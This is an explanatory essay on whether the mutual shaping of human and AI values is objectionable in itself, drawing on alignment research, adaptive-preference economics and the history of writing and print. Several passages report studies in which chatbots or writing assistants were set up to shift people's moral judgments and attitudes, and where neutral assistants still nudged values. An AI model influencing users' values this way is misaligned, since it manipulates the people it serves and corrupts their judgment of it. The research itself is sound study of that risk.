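# Whether human–AI value co-evolution is objectionable in itself

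## How people and AI systems shape each other's values

Human–AI value co-evolution is a process in which people's values shape AI systems and those systems in turn shape people's values. Developers train chatbots and assistants on text people have written and on people's judgments of which answers are good or bad. People then consult these systems about their jobs, their families and the letters they write, and some come away caring about slightly different things. People disagree about whether this mutual influence is objectionable in itself or only when something else is also wrong.

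Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, define coevolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. Their main case is the recommender system, the software that picks the next video or product. Users' choices become training data, the trained system influences what users choose next, and those choices feed another round of training. Value co-evolution is narrower, since it concerns only what people care about. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use the term for the relationship between personal assistants and their users, and they worry about where it leads. An earlier survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), treats value co-evolution as welcome, suggesting that people might take deliberate control of how their values change and that AI might even lead the process.

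### Values, preferences and beliefs

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as privacy, loyalty or success. Following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) add in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that each value's importance is relative to that of the person's other values. Almost everybody cares about both ambition and family, for example, but people differ over which they put first when a better job comes up in another city.

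Preferences are more specific than values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. It suggests keeping "values" for the most general level and "preferences" for priorities between particular options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference alone carries little information. Two people can prefer the same assistant, one because it is discreet and the other because it is funny. A wish for a short answer this afternoon may not come from any lasting value.

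Factual beliefs are also distinct from values. Someone who learns that an assistant deletes every message after reading it may drop an objection to it without caring any less about privacy. It is easy to miss this distinction in research on AI influence. Tomašev and colleagues cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. The effect is striking, but it was on factual beliefs rather than values.

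People's values change, usually slowly. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) traces values to culture and significant experiences, and adds that they guide behaviour, which in turn reshapes them. So a technology could change people's values without persuasion, by changing what they do every day.

### From people to systems

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want. An alignment target is whatever developers train a system to follow, such as values, preferences or written principles. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) lists six candidates: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed desires, interests and values. If a user opens every notification, an assistant that targets revealed preferences will send more, while one that targets the user's interests might send fewer. Shen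 and colleagues also record the worry that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, which matters a good deal for value co-evolution.

Some human values enter an AI system through its training text, before anyone has decided which values it should have, and nobody selects them one at a time. A language model first learns to continue enormous quantities of human writing, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that in doing so it picks up roughly how people use words like "helpful" and "honest". In *Claude's Constitution*, the company Anthropic says it expects the reasoning of its model Claude to draw on human concepts by default, because of the role of human text in training.

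Preference data is more deliberate. Human raters compare answers, developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, and they then adjust the system so that its answers score well. The usual assumption, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it out, is that people choose the better option most of the time but with some noise. For two answers A and B with scores U_A and U_B, it gives

$$P(\text{rater picks } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (U_A - U_B)}}$$

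where β measures how consistent the rater is. If A scores one point higher and β is 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time; if β is 3, about 95%. Developers run the formula backwards, from the choices to the scores. The rater's reasons drop out along the way, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a serious loss.

Companies also write down principles for their models. Anthropic's constitution describes at length the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses these principles during training to critique and revise its own responses, so the training does not rely only on human feedback. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a target to train toward and test against. OpenAI usually writes it zero to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour,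 and revises it as the company learns about users' preferences and hears from the public.

AI companies sometimes ask the public how their models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of contentious prompts. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

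Anthropic has consulted more people, though less directly about rules. Nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), told the company what they wanted from AI. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team responsible uses its research to inform changes to Claude's behaviour. The respondents were already using Claude, so it could have influenced the answers that may in turn shape its training.

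### From systems to people

AI systems can also influence people by helping them write. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about a debated issue using an assistant that researchers had set up to favour one side. Both the text and the attitudes people reported afterwards leaned towards that side. One plausible explanation is that people work out what they think partly from what they have just written.

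Advice can have a similar effect. In another study they summarise, researchers told a chatbot to change people's moral judgments. Five-minute chats with it changed those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. In both experiments, though, the researchers introduced the influence, and the change was in people's opinions on a particular question.

Rahman and colleagues studied what happens to people's values when nobody is trying to change them. They had 200 American adults each advise three strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the city they live in now. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything or advocate for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text that restated the considerations. After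 each dilemma, all participants filled in a values questionnaire.

The people who had chatted shifted from social concerns toward personal ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers, on a questionnaire scored from one to six. Most of the shift came from giving more weight to achievement and power, which Schwartz calls self-enhancement. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

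So an ordinary answer from an assistant can briefly reorder a person's priorities while they are making a decision that may matter, even if the answer doesn't advocate anything. The experiment gives no evidence that one conversation causes lasting change, and it cannot show what effect hundreds of conversations would have.

That gap matters most for companionship. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening regularly sees its reactions about what does and doesn't matter. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which users' descriptions of their own personality moved toward the traits of the chatbot they had talked to. Personality differs from values, so this evidence is at most suggestive, but if small shifts in values accumulate anywhere, they are likely to do so in a long companionship.

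Tomašev and colleagues put the two directions together in a mathematical model. Let V be the weight a user gives to some value, and M the assistant's estimate of that weight. At each step the assistant learns about the user, and the user drifts toward the assistant:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda (V_t - M_t), \qquad V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha (M_t - V_t)$$

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns and α is how strongly it influences the user. The full model adds other people, the wider environment and chance. Suppose the user starts at 0.8 and the assistant's estimate at 0.4, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. After one step the user is at 0.76 and the estimate at 0.60, and both settle at about 0.73. The estimate ends up perfectly accurate, partly because the assistant learned and partly because the user moved. The equations are assumptions, not measurements of real people, but they show why an assistant's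 close fit with its user is poor evidence that the assistant didn't influence the user's values.

### Five years of private messages

Suppose a company releases an assistant that reads people's private messages so it can draft replies and remember appointments. Most people object but use it anyway, because it saves time and because their friends use it. Five years later hardly anyone objects, and users rate the assistant highly in a survey. What does that rating show?

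The number shows that users are satisfied now, but several histories could have produced it. Users may have feared leaks that never happened, in which case they corrected a factual belief and care about privacy as much as ever. They may still dislike being read but have decided that the time saved is worth it, in which case a preference has changed but the value behind it has not. Or five years with the assistant may have made them care less about having a part of life that nothing else reads.

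Only the last history is a case of value co-evolution, because its users judge the assistant by a standard that the assistant helped to give them. If the company offers the rating as proof that it was right to override the early objections, it should explain why the later judgment is more trustworthy than the earlier one. A critic who dismisses the rating also needs a reason for preferring the earlier judgment, since the first-year objectors got some of their idea of privacy from the technologies they had grown up with.

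### What "objectionable in itself" means

Something is objectionable in itself if there is a reason against it that doesn't depend on its results or its other features. Other reasons can outweigh that one. Many people think of promise-breaking this way. It may be right to break a promise to drive a neighbour to hospital, but the fact that it breaks a promise is still a reason against doing so.

Two other objections are easy to confuse with this one. The first is to the values people ended up with. Someone might say that people who no longer mind having their messages read are worse off, or that their indifference is bad for friends whose messages sit in the same inbox. The second is to deceit or pressure. Someone might say that the company hid the setting that turned the reading off, or that employers made the assistant compulsory. This objection would stand even if the new values were an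 improvement.

Suppose neither complaint applies. The company told the truth throughout, anyone could leave without losing anything, and the values people arrived at are decent. The assistant still changed the standard by which its users now approve of it. If anything is still objectionable, then the two-way process is objectionable in itself.

If the loop between human and AI values is wrong in itself, then every widely used aligned system is suspect, however honest its makers, because alignment takes values from people and wide use influences those values in turn. Freezing the alignment target would not help much. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant with an outdated picture of its user keeps pulling the user back toward it, and they warn that whole groups could become stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances. If the loop is not wrong in itself, a critic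 has to identify which further feature makes it harmful. McKinlay and colleagues seem to assume that it is not wrong in itself, since they summarize the aim of value alignment research as managing the risks well enough that autonomous systems can affect human values for the better.

One position is that when people shape AI systems that in turn change people's values, this circularity is familiar and harmless in itself. Writing, print, broadcasting and the internet also changed the values by which people later judged them, and few people now hold that against the printing press. On this view, circularity alone is no defect in AI either. AI systems may still do harm, or their makers may deceive people, but the objection is then to the harm or deceit rather than to the circularity.

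The opposing position is that this feedback loop is a defect when AI is involved. The simplest version is that people's approval of a system cannot justify it if the system helped produce that approval. Other versions rest on what is new about AI: a few systems reach a very large number of people, they tailor what they say to each person in private, they change quickly, and their developers use human values directly as training material. Pedreschi and colleagues grant that society coevolved with the press, radio and television, but hold that AI recommenders have magnified pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity. Tomašev and colleagues call the risk from personalized assistants "qualitatively different" from that of earlier recommender systems. Neither group says that the loop is wrong in itself, and Pedreschi and colleagues think that people could steer it toward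 good outcomes. These differences answer the argument from precedent only if they amount to a difference in kind, either by raising an objection that did not apply to earlier media or by defeating a safeguard that used to work.

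## What is circular, and whether a changing standard can still judge

A standard is circular when the thing it judges helped produce it. For example, the message-reading assistant may have shaped the idea of privacy that its users apply when they judge it. A violinist who judges a former teacher with an ear the teacher trained also uses a circular standard. Few people would object to the violinist, so it helps to clarify what "circular" means before treating it as a complaint.

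Causal circularity means only that the thing being judged helped cause the standard used to judge it. Evidential circularity means that people's approval no longer helps anyone tell whether the thing is good. Justificatory circularity occurs when a power justifies itself by citing people's approval after producing that approval itself. Bernard Williams's critical theory principle rules out this third kind.

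The circularity in the violinist's case is only causal. The pupil could not hear a flat note at eight but can at eighteen, so the pupil's judgment of the teacher is now more reliable, even though the teacher's lessons helped shape it. The teacher's standing also doesn't depend on that judgment, because musicians who never studied with the teacher can listen too. This kind of circularity is ordinary. Parents, schools and languages help form the minds that later assess them, and we should expect the same of AI if Henry Farrell and co-authors are right that large models are cultural technologies, like writing and markets.

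Evidential and justificatory circularity can also occur without each other. Someone who grew up above the family restaurant may be a very unreliable judge of its cooking, but nobody's authority depends on that judgment. A guardian might, by contrast, take a child from its relatives without asking anyone and then raise the child very well. The grown child may accurately judge that the upbringing was good. That judgment is decent evidence about the upbringing, but it cannot have given the guardian the right to take the child, because the guardian needed that right years before anybody approved.

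### When approval stops being evidence

The loss of information can be put in numbers. Imagine a reviewer who thinks it equally likely that an assistant is good or bad for its users, and who then learns that one user approves of it. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's new confidence that the assistant is good should be

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{good}) + P(\text{approval} \mid \text{bad})}$$

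Suppose people approve of a good system 80% of the time and of a bad one 30% of the time. Approval then raises the reviewer's confidence that a system is good from 50% to about 73%. If both kinds of system make people fonder of whatever they are using, so that the rates rise to 90% and 85%, approval becomes more common but is almost no evidence that the system is good, since it raises the reviewer's confidence only to about 51%.

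The ratio between the two rates determines how much an approval should change the reviewer's confidence, and influence can raise that ratio as well as lower it. If long use taught people to spot a bad assistant, the rates might become 90% and 10%, and one approval would then lift the reviewer's confidence to 90%. The violin teacher's influence was of this kind. Causal circularity therefore doesn't settle how much evidence approval provides.

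Complaints are stronger evidence than praise in this example. With the rates at 90% and 85%, one user's disapproval lowers the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 40%, more than approval would raise it. A survey of a few thousand users could easily distinguish 90% approval from 85%, but the reviewer could interpret the result only by knowing beforehand what share of users would approve of a bad system. People the system has not influenced could help supply that number, but they are scarce when the system is widely used.

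Telling people about an influence does not necessarily undo it. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013) gave seriously ill patients forms on which to choose their goals for care at the end of life. The researchers had already ticked the box for comfort care on some forms and the box for prolonging life on others. Of the patients given the first form, 77% chose comfort care, compared with 43% of those given the second. The researchers then explained what they had done and invited everyone to reconsider, but only two of 132 patients changed their answer. Some of the others may have had good reasons for keeping theirs. Even so, a hospital could not use its patients' satisfaction to show that its form was the better one, because patients given the other form would have been satisfied too.

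### Judging too early or too late

Applying Bayes' rule assumes that "good" has a fixed meaning. The philosophers of technology Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek doubt this in *Ethics from Within* (2019). They build on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: people can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to change easily. Kudina and Verbeek add an ethical version. If people judge a technology early, they use values it has not yet affected, so they may condemn it for offending an idea that will soon mean something different. If they wait, they use values it has already altered.

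Their example is Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small screen and a camera, which Google began to supply to testers in 2013. Kudina and Verbeek studied online comments about it, particularly what people wrote about privacy. Very few of the commenters can have worn the device, but they were already working out what privacy would require when the person across the table might be filming without using their hands. Kudina and Verbeek conclude that people rework a value while they argue about a technology, and that ethicists should study values as they change. The best time to do so is when a technology is just entering society, because older and newer ideas are both in use and the design can still be changed.

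The evidence is modest because the comments come only from people who chose to comment, and nobody followed those people to see whether their values changed. The proposal does soften the dilemma, since someone who notices a shift while it is happening can still act on it. But a person can observe a value change in detail and still not know whether to welcome it, and Kudina and Verbeek do not offer a standpoint outside the process from which to decide.

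### A measuring rod that changes length

Welfare economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, without ruling on what people ought to want. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker observes that this works badly if the economy shapes those preferences. It is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. He suspects that economists have kept assuming fixed preferences for this reason. He tries to solve the problem mathematically by working out how preferences change, because a standard that changes in a known way can still be used to judge an economy.

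He proposes that people's preferences favour the status quo, meaning that they shift toward whatever a person has become used to. If someone consumes the same combination of goods x for long enough, their preferences settle into a stable set, ρ(x). Preferences favour the status quo if, whenever a person with preferences ρ(x) prefers y to x, they would still prefer y to x with preferences ρ(y). With such preferences, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences also satisfy the definition, as the special case in which getting used to things makes no difference.

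Von Weizsäcker calls these "adaptive preferences". The political theorist Jon Elster had already used that phrase for the preferences of people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes are sour. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) calls the two meanings closely related, but Elster took adaptation as a reason to distrust satisfied preferences, while von Weizsäcker relies on it to make them usable.

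A person used to A may prefer A to B, but prefer B to A once used to B. Asking which self is right doesn't settle which option is better. Von Weizsäcker instead looks for what he calls an improvement sequence, a series of steps in which each is an improvement by the preferences the person has at that point. If an improvement sequence leads from A to B and none leads from B to A, then B is in a certain sense better than A.

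He makes one explicit assumption about value, the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people prefer an improvement sequence to staying put, even though they know their wants will change along the way, provided they expect that the sequence will not take them back to the start. His first theorem is about whether they are justified in expecting this.

Status-quo-favouring preferences do not on their own rule out going in circles. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three options. A person used to A ranks them B, A, C from best to worst. Once used to B, the person ranks them C, B, A, and once used to C, the person ranks them A, C, B. Each ranking is consistent, and each option the person moves to becomes entrenched as the definition requires. Yet the person willingly goes from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A.

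Theorem 1 excludes such circles by adding three assumptions:

- **Continuity:** a sufficiently small change in the goods or in the preferences does not overturn a clear preference.
- **Non-satiation:** people prefer more of every good to less.
- **Regularity:** draw a curve through all the combinations that a person ranks equal to x, and draw it again for different preferences. The two curves either coincide or meet only at x.

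For more than two goods, he also assumes that any two-step improvement could instead pass through some mixture of its starting point and end point. Under these conditions, if preferences favour the status quo, a sequence of improvements never returns to its start.

The full proof is long, but he gives a short one for an easier case. Suppose that satisfaction U can be compared across different preferences, and that people get the most out of a given combination of goods when they are used to it. Then for a sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on,

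$$U(x_0;\rho(x_0)) < U(x_1;\rho(x_0)) \le U(x_1;\rho(x_1)) < U(x_2;\rho(x_1)) \le \dots$$

Moving to something better raises satisfaction, and getting used to it never lowers satisfaction, so the person cannot return to x₀. Most economists distrust comparisons of satisfaction across changing preferences, so von Weizsäcker gives a harder proof that avoids them, for a model in which preferences lag one period behind consumption. When preferences change continuously, he needs a further assumption, roughly that people never become less content with an unchanging situation as they get used to it.

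Theorem 2 recovers a fixed scale from the changing preferences. It assumes continuity, non-satiation, the absence of circles, and that at constant prices and income a person eventually buys the same things whatever their original tastes. There is then a function V, independent of past consumption, such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. It also follows that the person's preferences favour the status quo.

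### A worked example with coffee and tea

Von Weizsäcker illustrates the theory with two goods, which may as well be coffee and tea. Let z be the ratio of coffee to tea that someone buys, p the price of coffee relative to tea, and w an average of the ratios they bought in the past, with recent ones counting most. Demand is

$$z = b\,w^{\mu}\,p^{-1/\gamma}$$

where b is a basic taste for coffee, μ (at least 0 and less than 1) is the strength of habit, and 1/γ measures how strongly the person responds to prices before their habits change. If prices stay the same, w gradually catches up with z. Setting them equal gives the long-run ratio:

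$$z = b^{\frac{1}{1-\mu}}\,p^{-\frac{1}{\gamma(1-\mu)}}$$

With his values γ = 2 and μ = ½, the response to price doubles from ½ in the short run to 1 in the long run. Suppose b = 1 and coffee, which used to cost the same as tea, falls to a quarter of the price of tea. The person at first buys two cups of coffee for every cup of tea, then acquires more of a taste for coffee and ends up buying four.

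For these values, V ranks combinations by the number of coffees multiplied by the number of teas. The person's preferences at any moment rank them by w/coffees + 1/teas, where a lower score is better. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, for three monthly combinations.

| What the person is used to | 20 coffees, 20 teas | 40 coffees, 14 teas | 80 coffees, 10 teas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 coffees, 20 teas | 10.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
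| 40 coffees, 14 teas | 19.3 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| 80 coffees, 10 teas | 45.0 | 27.1 | 20.0 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. A person used to 20 coffees and 20 teas would refuse 80 coffees and 10 teas, but would accept 40 and 14. Once used to that, they would accept 80 and 10. V rises from 400 to 560 to 800, and no series of improvements leads back to a lower V.

This result supports the view that circularity alone is no defect. At every step, what the person drinks changes the standard by which they judge drinks, yet their choices still yield a consistent ranking. But later approval is not always enough to show that a change is an improvement. By definition, a person with status-quo-favouring preferences who approves of a change beforehand will also approve of it afterwards. They may also approve afterwards of a change they would have rejected beforehand, simply because they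 have got used to it. So the high rating that the message-reading assistant earns after five years does not show that its users are better off. To show that, the company would need a series of smaller steps, each of which its users would have accepted in advance.

### Preferences that turn against what one has

People might also tire of whatever they have. Suppose an assistant has a switch that stops it from reading users' messages. While it reads them, users come to miss having a part of life that nothing else reads, so they turn the reading off. After a year, they miss the assistant's drafts and reminders, so they turn it back on. Each time, they sincerely judge the new setting better than the old one. After ten years they are back at the setting they started with, even though a chart of their satisfaction with each change would look like steady progress.

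Von Weizsäcker gives a similar example with money. Someone sells a piano for €500, immediately misses it, and buys an equally good one for €700. A gift of €200 then restores the original position. Each transaction was an improvement by the person's own standards, but together they left the person no better off.

He thinks that people are mostly not like this. In experiments, people value a coffee mug more highly if they own it. He adds that traders could easily exploit anyone whose preferences turned against what they had, and that such people would either learn from their losses or, over the long history of the species, leave fewer descendants. The economist Christoph Vanberg points out in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* (2014) that refuting this kind of preference does not establish that people favour the status quo, since other theories could explain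 why their behaviour is fairly predictable. Vanberg does grant that status-quo-favouring preferences capture something important about human psychology.

The evidence has a further problem when the subject is values. Von Weizsäcker counts habit, imitation, and the difficulty of finding and switching to alternatives, among other things, in favour of his hypothesis. He does this deliberately, because he wants to respect people's choices whatever caused them. But his theory then cannot distinguish a user who stays with an assistant because moving ten years of records would be very difficult from one who has come to care less about privacy.

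### Where the theorems stop helping

Theorem 2 assumes that people end up in the same place wherever they start. Von Weizsäcker admits that this assumption can fail. A person may then settle at a local optimum, where every small change they can afford looks worse, although a much better position exists further away. An improvement sequence may lead there, but the person would have to know about it and borrow to pay for its early steps. He suspects that health care financing works this way. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system, and he guesses that the three systems differ in V. If so, two of the countries could do better but probably never will.

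Von Weizsäcker uses the same idea to judge advertising. Economists used to say that persuasive advertising distorts people's true preferences, meaning the ones they had before seeing it. He asks why the earlier preferences should be the true ones, given that new products change preferences too and nobody minds. He suggests objecting to an advertisement if it keeps people at an inferior resting point that they would otherwise leave, as cigarette advertising might. This test is sensible, but the objection is to a bad result, so it doesn't support the idea that shaping the standard is objectionable in itself.

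Vanberg questions the theory's foundations, including the Improvement Axiom. The axiom seems right for learning the piano but much less so for drinking or smoking, where the person may also want each step at the time. Vanberg also worries that an official could use V to justify coercion, even though the theory is meant to respect individual choice. In the coffee example, the official could insist on 80 coffees and 10 teas straight away, over the person's sincere refusal, on the ground that this is truly better. Vanberg argues that if respecting people means letting them choose, nobody needs a single correct ranking, and it hardly matters whether preferences favour the status quo.

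The same worry applies to companies. Von Weizsäcker praises "preference entrepreneurs" such as Steve Jobs, who launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand but later buy in large numbers. People can choose not to buy a phone, but the argument is much harder to accept when a company reads people's messages despite their objections, because predicting that people will approve is different from having their permission.

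In a 2014 article on markets and democracy, von Weizsäcker adds that people's preferences remain a legitimate measure of their welfare provided the influences on them compete and none has a monopoly. Later critics agree that competition matters but doubt that it is enough. Someone facing dozens of rival influences may feel overwhelmed and fall back on the default option. The critics think people also need to be able to examine how they came to want what they want.

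The largest gap is between consumer goods and moral values. Non-satiation makes sense for coffee, but it is unclear what having more of every value would mean when values compete for priority. V also ranks one person's consumption by that person's preferences, whereas a decision about private messages affects the friends who wrote them. Von Weizsäcker considers influence between people a vast field for further work, and notes that how it works depends on the available information technology. One part of his book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024) is about this influence.

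More fundamentally, an improvement sequence has the same structure as a slippery slope. Someone appalled by the idea of reading a partner's messages might agree to share locations, then passwords, then an inbox, and approve of each step beforehand. Theorem 1 guarantees at most that further improvements will not lead this person back to the start. It cannot show whether the couple became more trusting or lost something worth keeping. A coffee drinker has little to be wrong about beyond their own tastes, but most people think they can be wrong about how to treat each other.

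### The earlier self or the later one

Some changes are too abrupt to divide into small steps. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about. The entry *Transformative Experience* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives falling in love for the first time as an example. A person deciding whether to have such an experience cannot fully know what it will be like or what they will prefer afterwards. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that this limits planning by groups as well as by individuals. A society deciding whether to live with AI companions may face the same limit.

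Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, a small change to how a choice is presented, should make people better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find that this test gives no unique answer when a choice transforms the chooser, because people might be happy whichever way they went. They think that comparing welfare directly might settle which option is better, though the two lives may be hard to measure on one scale. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes an earlier version of the worry, that people may endorse a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

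On Richard Pettigrew's general approach to such choices, a person should combine the values of their earlier, present and later selves in a weighted average. Suppose the present self scores the message-reading assistant at −6 compared with going without it, and the self who has lived with it for five years would score it at +4. With equal weights the average is −1, so the person should decline. If the later self gets 70% of the weight, the average is +1 and the person should accept.

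With the average, a company cannot justify a change merely by producing a contented later self, because the earlier self's objection still counts. But the result depends on the weights, and someone has to choose them using some set of values. A later self who changed their mind after long reflection also seems to deserve more weight than one whom a company manipulated. Weighting them differently requires considering how the change happened, which the two scores leave out.

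### Revising standards from within

Coherentists would say that this search for a neutral judge was hopeless. On their view, a belief or standard is justified by how well it fits with the others a person holds, and no standard stands outside that set. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, replacing one plank while standing on the rest. The first-year objectors to the assistant are in the same position as the fifth-year enthusiasts, since they too can defend their idea of privacy only by appealing to other things they believe and care about.

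Von Weizsäcker reaches a similar view from economics. Following Karl Popper, who favoured piecemeal reform over designs for an ideal society, he gives up the search for a perfect arrangement and asks only whether the next change is an improvement. On this view, people can still criticise a changed value. They might notice that their new indifference to being read conflicts with their anger when a colleague opens their post, and revise one or the other.

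If coherentists are right, causal circularity cannot be an objection to AI in particular, because it affects every standard anyone has. But coherentist revision still requires some values to stay in place while others are revised. A person can use a belief about friendship to correct a new attitude to privacy only if the same influence has not already reshaped the belief about friendship to match. An influence that changed many values together could leave them consistent with one another, and the person would find nothing to correct.

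## How writing, print, broadcasting and the internet changed values

The argument from precedent depends on a historical claim that has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that a medium changed some of people's values. For example, television might have led couples to want two children instead of five. The stronger version is that a medium changed the values by which people judge that medium. This would be true of television if years of watching it made people care more about being entertained and less about being informed, and they then praised television for entertaining them. The argument requires the stronger version, because people's standard is circular only if the medium they are judging changed it.

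Evidence for the weaker claim, that a medium changed people's values, also gives some support to the stronger claim, that it changed how they judge the medium itself. Suppose a priest complains that soap operas are putting people off large families. A viewer who wants five children may take this seriously, while a viewer who has come to want two, partly because of soap operas, may see nothing to complain about. If people judge a medium by its effects on society, any value it has changed can affect their judgment. But to fully support the stronger claim, researchers would have to show that people's judgment of the medium did change, and they have rarely looked.

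### How technologies change values

John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who write about the ethics of technology, describe six ways in which a technology can change people's moral beliefs and habits. They leave open whether right and wrong themselves ever change, and they don't think technology alone determines how those beliefs and habits change.

A technology can give people new options. Once ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, doctors could save organs for donation that they would previously have lost, and people had to decide whether this was acceptable. Most ethicists concluded that it was, and the same debate produced a new definition of death. A technology can also change the consequences of an action. People are less polite in anonymous YouTube comments because they don't have to face the person they insult the next day, as they would with a colleague.

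Other changes happen within relationships. Phones and the internet put people in touch with distant strangers, who may come to matter to them morally. Email changed what colleagues expect of each other, so that a slow reply can seem rude. The internet also shifted some power from American car dealers to their customers. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that salespeople became more honest once buyers could compare prices online and escape an unpleasant negotiation by hanging up.

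Finally, a technology can change how people see a situation. Ultrasound shows expectant parents a picture of the foetus, which may strengthen their conviction that it is a child or lead them to think of it as a patient. Soap operas may do this too, by showing viewers what a normal family looks like.

These examples make it believable that media change values, but they don't show how much. To measure this, researchers have to compare people who had access to a medium with similar people who did not, which is easier for recent media than for ancient ones.

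### Writing

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about the god Theuth, who invents writing and offers it to King Thamus of Egypt as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will weaken memory, because people will rely on written marks instead of remembering, and that they will seem wise without having learned much. He adds that Theuth is too fond of his invention to judge its effects on users. Socrates then complains that a text, unlike a person, cannot answer questions.

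In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Thamus judges writing by whether it trains the memory, and Socrates judges it by whether it can take part in a discussion. Most people today would think first of other things, such as whether writing lets them check what a contract said ten years ago. They may care less about memory because they grew up with writing, which would be evidence that writing changed their values. Or they may believe that a good memory is less useful when records exist, in which case a factual belief has changed rather than a value. The dialogue is evidence only of how Plato, himself a writer, thought someone might object to writing.

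In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary critic Ian Watt argued that without writing, people's accounts of the past drift to fit the present. In Gonja, in what is now northern Ghana, people around 1900 said that the founder of their state had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and people said that the founder had five sons. The story could change without anyone lying, because there was no older version to compare it with. Goody and Watt thought that alphabetic writing had helped the Greeks separate history from myth, develop formal logic and question inherited ideas. If they were right, writing led people to value consistency with the record, which is a standard that strongly favours writing.

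Literacy usually arrives together with schools, cities and governments, so its effects are hard to distinguish from theirs. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole describe how they separated literacy from schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia. The Vai have had their own script since the early nineteenth century. They learn it at home from a friend or relative and use it mainly for letters and accounts, while those who read English learn to do so at school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who read Vai but had never been to school with neighbours who could not read at all.

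Being able to read Vai mostly didn't help people sort objects or solve logic puzzles, as it should have if writing itself produced logical and abstract thinking. People who had been to school did better, especially at explaining their answers. Reading and writing Vai helped with narrower skills, such as describing a board game to someone who couldn't see it, which is a little like writing a letter.

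This is a serious problem for Goody and Watt's account, at least as a claim about individuals. A defender could reply that the Vai had no large written literature to argue with, and that the changes in Greece took centuries. Scribner and Cole mainly tested how people think, so their results don't settle whether writing changed what people care about.

### Print

In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimated that European cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Simply comparing cities could not establish that presses caused the conversions, because printers preferred rich and educated cities, which might have turned Protestant anyway. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had developed his press. Printing spread outward from there, so closer cities were more likely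 to get a press early, whatever their religious leanings.

The method works only if being close to Mainz affected a city's religion solely through printing, once Rubin had adjusted for what he could measure. Historians may doubt that, since cities near Mainz also shared trade routes, rulers and a language with the places where Luther's movement began. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns the official religion of cities, which a prince or town council often chose. A city could therefore become Protestant without an immediate change in its residents' values.

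The economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold studied competition between printers by using the deaths of established printers, which made room for new ones, as chance changes in the local market. Cities where more printers competed produced more Protestant books and were more likely to pass laws establishing the Reformation. The Reformation's spread therefore seems to have depended on how the printing trade was organised as well as on the press itself.

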